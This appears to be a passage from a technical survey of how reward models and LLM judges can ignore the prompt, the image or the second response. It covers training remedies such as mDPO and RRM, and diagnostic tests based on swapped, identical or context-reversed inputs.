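With Gemma-2-9B-it, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, while the researchers' version of RRM reached 85.93%. With the 2-billion-parameter model, RRM was more accurate (75.51% against 74.54%). Accuracy on safety fell at both sizes, by 1.5 and 4.2 points, because a safe answer to a harmful request often has to depart from what the prompt asks for.

Another test used longer rewrites of good responses, some of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher only 50.0% of the time, while the new model did so 64.2% of the time. Both versions were long and polite and differed mainly in how well they answered the question, so this result is better evidence of prompt use than overall accuracy is.

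### Preference training that ignores images

A prompt can include an image, which a model can ignore while still using the text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, showed this in DPO, where the policy itself supplies the reward for a response:

r(m, q, y) = β log[π(y | m, q) / π0(y | m, q)],

where m is the image, q is the question, and π0 is the policy before training. The researchers trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that reads text and images, on 10,000 preference pairs. They then repeated the training with all the images removed from the pairs. On MMHalBench, a test of whether answers describe things that are not in the image, the version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

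The same cancellation explains why this can happen. Both responses share the image, and if the better one is recognisable from its text, the loss can fall without visual information. The researchers' method, mDPO, adds a term that compares one response under two images:

−log σ(r(m, q, w) − r(m′, q, w)),

where m′ is an altered image that gives less support for the response. A model that ignores the image gives both the same reward, so this term cannot fall below ln 2. mDPO also includes a term that pushes the reward of the better response above zero, because DPO can otherwise widen the gap while making both responses less likely.

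The table shows the results for Bunny. The MMHalBench score runs from zero to six, and the last column gives the percentage of responses on another test, Object HalBench, that mention an object missing from the image:

| Training | MMHalBench score | Responses with a missing object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| mDPO without the image comparison | 2.36 | 40.3 |
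| mDPO without the positive-reward term | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 |

Removing the image comparison hurt performance more than removing the other term, so this ablation isolates the part of the method that forces the model to use the image. The gain was largest on questions with false premises about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17. A model that relies on the question alone tends to accept such premises. On a third test, the model trained with this method mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the image, compared with 74.1% for DPO, so part of the reduction in errors may come from saying less.

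*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found the same shortcut in separate reward models for images and text. Removing the images in training or testing hardly reduced accuracy on data similar to the training data, even for models trained with images. The models consistently did badly on different data, where the text no longer indicated the better response.

### Changing only the neglected input

These failures have a common remedy, which is to hold fixed what the shortcut uses and vary what it ignores. Suppose a model uses input A and ignores input B. The developer makes two examples with the same A and different Bs, chosen so that one should score higher, and trains the model to rank them. A model that ignores B gives both the same score and has a loss of ln 2 on every such pair. The comparison of r(w, l) with r(w, w) in the PIT loss has this form, as do several other methods:

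| Method | Held fixed | Varied | What should score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | First response, w | Second response | w against l, rather than against itself |
| mDPO | Question and response | Image | The response with the original image |
| Response-conditioned Bradley-Terry | Response | Prompt | The response with the prompt it suits better |
| ACWM-RM | Robot video | Actions | The video with the actions that produced it |

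#### Two prompts for one response

Cai and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry model to prompts instead of responses. The probability that response y suits prompt x1 better than prompt x2 is

σ(s(x1, y) − s(x2, y)).

Now f(y) cancels, so a bias toward long or well-formatted answers cannot reduce the loss. The researchers make the pairs by adding length limits to existing prompts. The better egg answer has eight words, so it should score higher with the original prompt than with one that adds "Use five words or fewer." The worse answer has six words, so it should score higher when the prompt adds "Use ten words or fewer" than with no limit. The rule for this second label is somewhat arbitrary, since meeting a limit does not obviously make an answer better, but it is necessary.

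This happens because f(y) has cancelled but g(x) has not. A score for the prompt alone has no effect on the loss in ordinary preference pairs, but it can reduce the loss in these pairs. If the prompt with a length limit always lost, the model could learn to give low scores to every prompt that contains one, regardless of the response. When Cai and colleagues trained with only the pairs in which the response violated the limit, the model lowered its score for prompts with a limit even when the response met it. Training with only the other kind of pair also produced a bias.

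The ablation tested four models on pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that length no longer indicated the better response. Accuracy was about 70 to 72% after training on both kinds of prompt pair, 50 to 59% after training on only one kind, and 56 to 61% after training on ordinary preference pairs alone. The method therefore worked only when the altered prompt won in some training comparisons and lost in others.

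#### Responses from other prompts

RRM addresses the same problem with existing data. When Liu and colleagues give a preference pair a prompt from elsewhere in the dataset, they change its label from a win to a tie. Before filtering, each original pair appears once with its own prompt and twice with other prompts. A model that ignores the prompt has to make the same prediction all three times. Its best option is to predict a two-thirds chance that w is better, which gives an average loss of 0.64. A model that uses the prompt can reach 0.46.

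Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from difficult chats, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. The researchers suggest that features unrelated to the prompt matter less in mathematics and coding. But when Lu and colleagues adapted RRM to a pointwise model, reasoning improved by more than eight points, and safety, which had improved in the original study, fell by almost nine. The overall gain is therefore better established than any explanation of its source.

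Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the better responses in the training data. They then added the same phrase to some of a policy's answers and used each reward model to pick the best answer. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, although its training method did not specify which cue to avoid.

#### One robot video with two sets of actions

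Some models generate a video of what a robot will do, given a starting image and a sequence of commands. A reward model for these videos has to judge both how realistic they look and whether the robot's movements match the commands. *ACWM-RM* (Hong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains one on 506,300 pairs. In 156,300 of them, the same real video is paired once with the commands recorded with it and once with an altered copy of those commands. In the other 350,000, the commands are the same and two generated videos differ in visual quality.

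The researchers did not alter the actions for generated videos, because a generated video may not follow its original actions. Altered actions could then match the video better, which would make the label wrong.

The reward model predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the actions, then compares its prediction with the actual frame. Before preference training, it learned to make these predictions from real videos. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, on new pairs of both kinds. For generated videos, the better one is the video that follows the commands more closely:

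| Training | Real video, different actions | Same actions, different generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of pair | 91.6 | 88.6 |
| Only pairs with different actions | 91.6 | 71.8 |
| Only pairs with different videos | 82.5 | 77.3 |
| Both kinds, without learning to predict frames first | 85.0 | 62.0 |

A model could fit both kinds of training pair without relating the actions to the video, by recognising altered actions from the commands alone and poor videos from the images alone. A model that had learned only to recognise altered actions would score 50% in the last column, where both videos have the same actions. The model trained only on different actions scored 71.8%, so it had learned more than that. However, the model in the last row, which had no prior training on frame prediction, reached 85.0% on altered actions but only 62.0% on generated videos, as one would expect if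 it partly relied on signs of alteration in the commands.

When Hong and colleagues used the full reward model for reinforcement learning, a measure of how closely the generated videos followed the given actions rose from 14.84 to 16.41. A reward based only on visual similarity to real recordings lowered it to 14.05. The algorithm compares videos generated from the same actions, so recognising altered actions could not have produced the gain. Better-looking videos alone are also an unlikely explanation, so the gain most plausibly came from rewarding the match between actions and video.

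### Mismatches that are too easy to spot

The altered input has to be wrong in a way that the model can detect only by making the intended comparison. A photograph of a car will not support an answer about eggs, and a model can notice this without looking at the details of either. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the worse image for mDPO:

| Worse image | MMHalBench score | Responses with a missing object (%) |
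|---|---|---|
| Random image | 2.81 | 40.7 |
| Random crop, 0 to 20% | 2.96 | 27.0 |
| Random crop, 20 to 50% | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| Standard image distortions | 2.82 | 32.3 |

Random images were much less effective than crops at preventing mentions of missing objects. The researchers say this is because random images are too easy to identify. The distortions, by contrast, may not make an image clearly worse, in which case the label is unreliable.

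RRM's off-topic responses have the same weakness. The method makes 14 new examples from each original pair. Liu and colleagues expected most of them to be too easy, so they ran their ordinary reward model on half of the new examples and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The size of the final training set implies that they discarded about two-thirds. For ties, this filter keeps the pairs where the model still clearly prefers one response under an unrelated prompt, and these pairs reveal a prompt-free reward. The researchers did not report results without the filter, so its contribution is unknown.

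Some altered robot actions are also harder to recognise than others. Hong and colleagues made some by changing numbers, such as the size or direction of a movement, and others by changing what the robot does, such as closing its gripper at the wrong moment. On familiar tasks, the reward model recognised 97.9% of the numerical changes and 86.1% of the others. It would have learned much less from a dataset with only numerical changes once it had mastered them.

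Easy examples can do harm as well as waste computation. Mao and colleagues made pairs in which a small change to the prompt reverses the preference. If the originally preferred response was longer, they added an instruction to answer as briefly as possible and labelled the shorter response as better. Otherwise, they asked for the longest possible answer. A model that ignores the prompt cannot fit both the original and the reversed pairs, so training on both should have forced the model to use the prompt.

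The model trained with reversed pairs averaged 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on original pairs. It had learned to prefer the responses that people had originally rejected, regardless of the prompt. The researchers attribute this to the reversed pairs being easier, since length alone is enough to judge them. Their method for selecting pairs raised accuracy to 51.6%. Cai and colleagues had a similar result when they added length instructions to prompts and compared two responses in the usual way. The models quickly learned to follow the instructions, but their accuracy in judging quality rose at first and then fell.

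PIT's self-comparisons are an extreme case of an easy mismatch, which is why a copy detector can satisfy them.

A test can also be so demanding that it provides no signal. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) studied models that process both images and sound. It considered a reinforcement learning reward that the model would earn only if swapping the relevant input, say the sound, reversed its preferred answer and swapping the other input did not. A check before training showed that every completion would have earned zero, leaving the algorithm nothing to reinforce. By the time the model had written out its reasoning, its answer depended far more on that text than on the image or the sound.

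## Testing whether a reward model uses each of its inputs

A developer can test whether a reward model uses each response by changing one response at a time and measuring how much the score changes. Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show whether the model uses the second response, y2, because a model that ignores y2 can still score r(w, l) above r(l, w).

### Changing one response at a time

Two responses can fill the two slots in four ways. Suppose a model returns these scores:

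| First response | Second response is w | Second response is l | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| l | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| Average | −0.05 | 0.15 | |

Changing the first response from l to w raises the average score by 3.9. Changing the second response from w to l should raise it by the same amount, since the first response is then compared with a worse one, but it raises the score by only 0.2. The model still ranks the pair correctly, with a predicted probability of 98%, because r(w, l) exceeds r(l, w) by 4.1.

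For any four scores, the margin is the sum of the two effects, here 3.9 + 0.2 = 4.1. A model with two effects of 2.05 would therefore have the same accuracy and difference loss. Checking the order of the scores would not help either, because all four are already in the order that the PIT loss favours. A better measure is the second effect divided by the first, which is 0.05 here and 1 for a model that returns the true gap.

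A developer who normally combines the scores from both orders should run this test on scores from only one order, because subtracting one order's score from the other's makes the two effects equal, whatever the network has learned.

### Adding a third response

A copy detector, which returns 0 when the two responses are identical and f(y1) otherwise, passes the two-by-two test. With f(w) = 2 and f(l) = −2, it returns the same four scores as a model that correctly measures a true gap of 2, so both its effects are 2. The test doesn't catch it because the test includes the two cells that compare a response with itself, which are the only cells where y2 changes the copy detector's score.

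A third response, m, of middling quality solves the problem. For the egg question, m could be "About six minutes", which gives a time but leaves out the cold water. If m lies halfway between w and l, the scores should be:

| Comparison | True gap | Copy detector |
|---|---|---|
| w against l | 2 | 2 |
| w against m | 1 | 2 |
| m against l | 1 | 0 |
| m against w | −1 | 0 |

The true gap between w and its rival halves when m replaces l, but the copy detector returns 2 both times because neither rival is identical to w. Putting m first gives a test that works even if the distances from m to w and l are unknown. m should score higher against l than against w, but a copy detector gives it the same score against both. Comparing these two scores with each other, instead of with zero, also removes any offset the model adds to all its scores for a prompt.

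The prompts should be new to the model, since it could have memorised which training responses won. The developer also has to know that m is between the other two responses in quality. Annotators can rank all three responses, or an editor can make m by removing a correct detail from w. These edits usually shorten the response, so m should be longer than w in some test cases, in case the model is only comparing lengths.

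### Splitting the variance of the score

With more responses, the same idea gives an estimate of how much of the score depends on each input. For a fixed prompt, any pairwise score can be written as

r(y1, y2) = μ + a(y1) + b(y2) + c(y1, y2),

where μ is the average score, a is the effect of the first response, b is the effect of the second, and c is their interaction. Each of the last three averages to zero over either response it depends on. The variance of the score is then the variance of a plus the variance of b plus the variance of c. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance.

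To estimate the parts, a developer can collect twenty responses to a prompt, randomly assign ten to the first slot and ten to the second, and score all 100 combinations. The average of all the scores estimates μ. Each row's average minus μ estimates a for that first response, and each column's average minus μ estimates b for that second response. The remainder in each cell is c, the interaction. In a 10-by-10 grid, the row and column averages also include about a tenth of the interaction's variance, so the developer should subtract that amount from the estimated variances of a and b. The developer can then repeat the procedure on many prompts to average the results and see how much the estimates vary.

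If the responses in the two slots have the same spread of quality, the shares should be:

| Model | First response (%) | Second response (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap, g(y1) − g(y2) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| First response only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9f(y1) − 0.1f(y2) | 98.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Copy detector | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure cycle | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Using different responses in the two slots keeps exact copies out of the grid. If a three-by-three grid used w, m and l in both slots, a third of the copy detector's variance would seem to come from the second response and the interaction.

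A large share for the second response shows that y2 affects the score, but the effect could be in the wrong direction. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that language models acting as judges gave the same answer different ratings when they also saw other answers. The ratings shifted in opposite directions for different judges, and hardly at all for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer should therefore also check that b(y2) falls as the quality of y2 rises.

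The same grid works for prompts, with prompts as rows and responses as columns. In this grid, only the interaction between prompt and response counts as evidence that a pointwise model uses the prompt.

### Removing an input and retraining

An older test measures how well a model performs without one of its inputs. It became widely known through work on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each of the three labels.

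Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. The table compares their accuracy, in per cent, with always choosing the most common label:

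| Study and dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues, SNLI | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| Poliak and colleagues, SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| Gururangan and colleagues, MultiNLI (similar sources) | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| Gururangan and colleagues, MultiNLI (new sources) | 52.3 | 35.2 |

The workers' habits made the labels easier to guess. They often wrote contradictions by adding words such as "no" or "nobody", and entailed sentences by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". In the study by Poliak and colleagues, the hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On one of them, it reached 86.6% accuracy, while the best published model that used both sentences had reached 80.6%.

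Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove such clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's test data and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

In natural language inference, a hypothesis alone should give almost no information about whether a premise entails it, so high accuracy from the hypothesis alone points to a flaw in the dataset. In preference data, a single response does carry information about whether it will win, so a model that never sees y2 can be accurate even when the data is sound, as the pointwise model of Nie and colleagues was. Removing the prompt or an image is a more informative test, as in the mDPO experiments that retrained a model without images.

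#### When the reduced model fails

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a model predicts its labels poorly when one input is removed. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding code words to SNLI. For example, the letter A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant "entailment", while A and F meant "contradiction". Each letter appeared equally often with all three labels, so a single letter was no help in predicting the label. A model given both sentences could predict every label from the pair of letters, without understanding either sentence.

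They also found a natural example in SNLI. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the noun, the classifier correctly labeled 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the noun was "camera". People in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so the word suggested a contradiction, although it doesn't logically rule out crying.

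The cue a copy detector uses is whether the two responses are identical. Like the code words, this cue can be detected only by comparing both responses, so a model trained on just one response from each pair could not reveal that the training data reward exact matching.

#### When the reduced model succeeds

High accuracy without an input does not prove that the full model ignores it. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that full models were ignoring the premise, because they were much less accurate on the "hard" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. But the hard examples may also be harder for a model that reads both sentences properly.

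Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, directly tested models given the full input. They chose examples that a model could label correctly from the hypothesis alone or from word counts, then rewrote the context (the premise, in SNLI) so that the correct label changed. A model relying on the unchanged hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

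Srikanth and Rudinger made 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset. A RoBERTa model trained on the full input gave the new correct label about 73% of the time on the SNLI half and about 75% on the other. The model had therefore learned to use the context even though the training data did not always require it. The one weak result was 42% accuracy on examples changed from "neutral" to "entailment", so the paper's title slightly overstates the case. They conclude that a strong reduced model is a warning sign, and that only a test of the full model can confirm the problem.

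*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same distinction to language-model judges that look for the error in a record of an agent's actions. Its test moves one cue within a record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the verdict must come from moving the cue.

### Replacing an input in the finished model

Deleting an input from a trained model is quicker than retraining the model without it, but the result is hard to interpret. If the prediction stays the same, the model may not need the input, but if it changes, the model may have used the input or may be reacting to a blank it didn't see in training. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) avoids blanks by replacing one part of an example with the corresponding part of another example drawn at random.

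In language inference, a random premise usually has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes "neutral". The researchers took examples that the model did not label neutral, replaced each premise with five random ones in turn, and counted how often the prediction changed. They checked 50 replacements per dataset by hand and found that the label should change in 92 to 100% of them, except in SNLI, where the figure was only 70%. They dropped SNLI because of this. Its captions mention so many men, women and dogs that a random premise is often still relevant to the hypothesis.

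The results depended mostly on the dataset. When the researchers replaced part of the input, models changed their predictions 97 to 100% of the time on RTE, a small inference dataset, but only 47 to 82% of the time on MultiNLI. Accuracy without one input poorly predicted how often this happened. On SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension, a model trained on questions alone reached 98.5% accuracy, yet models trained on the full input changed their predictions at least 97.6% of the time.

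Accuracy on the full input could also move in the opposite direction from the share of predictions that changed. GPT-3 became more accurate on MultiNLI when its instructions included more worked examples, but the share of predictions that changed fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three sets of examples.

Elazar and colleagues also trained T5-large on additional randomly paired sentences labeled "neutral". The share of changed predictions rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Part of that improvement may come from a new shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that a model can do almost perfectly on their test by checking whether the two sentences share words, because random pairs rarely do.

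For a pairwise reward model, the equivalent test replaces y2 with a response to another prompt. The score should rise, since almost any relevant answer is better than an irrelevant one. A copy detector would fail this test because its score would stay the same. A model that checked only whether y2 was on topic would pass, so the test also needs to include responses of middling quality to the original prompt.

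### Giving judges two identical responses

Researchers have used identical responses mainly to test general language models that act as judges. These judges read two answers and either pick a winner or declare a tie, so they should declare a tie when the answers are identical. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, report that their judges always did so.

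The same judges did much worse on answers that were merely similar. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked the judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The inconsistencies were mostly due to position bias. Newer judges can have this bias too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%.

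Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested both abilities on the same material. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself, and then compared it with a worse answer of similar length. Each judge worked under neutral and stricter instructions. The table gives the number of times it chose a winner between copies, and how often it chose the better of two different answers, with ties and invalid replies counted as failures:

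| Judge | Copies, neutral | Better answer, neutral (%) | Copies, strict | Better answer, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 82.4 | 0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0 | 90.7 | 0 | 89.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 89.2 | 0 | 86.8 |

Qwen2.5-32B never chose between copies, but under the strict instructions it picked the better answer little more than half the time, and its ties on different answers rose from 1 to 67 out of 204. A judge that declared every comparison a tie would make no errors on copies. Under the neutral instructions, gpt-oss-120b made two errors on copies but had a high success rate on different answers. Two errors are too few to establish a fault, but they show that a judge can also do well on different answers while making errors on copies.

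A smaller experiment in the same paper comes close to a test for copy detectors. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements. Llama-3.1-8B had declared a tie on all 40 copies of ordinary text, but it chose a winner every time it compared one of these pairs. In 58 of the 60 pairs, it chose the same slot in both orders. Qwen2.5-32B, which had also declared a tie on every copy, chose a winner about 26% of the time. A model can therefore judge copies correctly and still be very poor at recognizing equal quality, although the experiment covered only ten tasks.

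Judges can do better when equality is easy to establish. Three newer models compared pairs of short programs that did the same thing in different ways, and all three declared a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders. Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b also preferred a correct program to a faulty one at least 95% of the time.

#### Near-copies and trained reward models

A trained reward model outputs a number rather than a tie, so a developer has to compare the size of r(y, y), the score for a response paired with itself, with the size of a typical r(w, l), the score for a preferred response paired with a rejected one. Methods that subtract the scores from the two orders always give zero for exact copies, so a developer has to test them with near-copies.

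Kumar and colleagues tested their pairwise models by putting the same answer in both slots and adding a short sentence to one copy. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on legal questions from Reddit, where it agreed with readers' preferences 79% of the time. It preferred the copy beginning "I am a woman." to the plain copy in 98.8% of cases.

A preference rate does not show how much the scores differed, because a tiny difference in a consistent direction would give the same rate. But adding the sentence to the worse of two different answers lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, so the effect was often larger than the quality difference the model estimated. The model may have compared the two texts and overvalued the sentence, or it may have scored each first response without using the second. Varying y2 while keeping y1 the same would distinguish these explanations.

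### Contexts that reverse the preference

Researchers can test whether a model uses the prompt by keeping the same two responses and changing the context so that the other response becomes better. A model that ignores the context ranks the responses the same way both times, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built more than 20,000 such paired examples with GPT-4 Turbo. In one, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay is the one with facts about nutrition and history under one context, and the one about the food industry under the other.

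Some contexts were brief criteria and others described the user's situation. The table gives accuracy on the test examples, in per cent:

| Model | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 51.8 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 or less | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral RM after training on paired contexts | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
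| People (100 examples) | – | 97.0 | 95.0 |

Existing models clearly used the context, but they missed many reversals that people recognised, especially when the models had to infer from a situation what mattered. After training on similar examples, Mistral RM was about as accurate as people. The researchers deliberately made the preferences easy to judge once the context was known, so these results may overstate the models' ability.

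An ordinary benchmark can fail to show such differences. On Preference Bench, which also supplies a criterion with each comparison, Mistral RM scored 89.4% without the criterion and 91.5% with it, so a model could score well there while ignoring the criterion almost completely.

Pitis and colleagues then tried contexts that should override the usual preference. One was a request for nonsense and random ratings, which should have reduced agreement with the original labels to about 50%. Mistral RM still agreed with them 80.8% of the time on Preference Bench. Another was a request for bad answers, which should have reduced agreement to well below 50%, but Llama 3 Instruct (8B) agreed with the original labels 86.5% of the time. With the same request, even the model trained on paired contexts agreed 51.8% of the time on conversations from Chatbot Arena, although its agreement fell to 29.3% on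 Preference Bench. Models that did well with ordinary criteria therefore did not reliably follow unusual ones.

*RMGAP* (2026) extends the design to four responses, each with a prompt written to make it the best choice. The prompts describe a realistic need without naming the style they call for, which makes it harder for a reward model to choose by matching a keyword in the prompt to a feature of the response. Two paraphrases of each prompt test whether the model's choice stays the same when the wording changes.

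*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gives safety judges short explanations of regional or recent terms that they may not know, and measures how often the verdict flips. The explanations don't change the correct label, so a flip is an improvement only if the first verdict was wrong. The researchers therefore report accuracy alongside the flip rate, since a judge that changed its verdicts at random would also appear sensitive to context.
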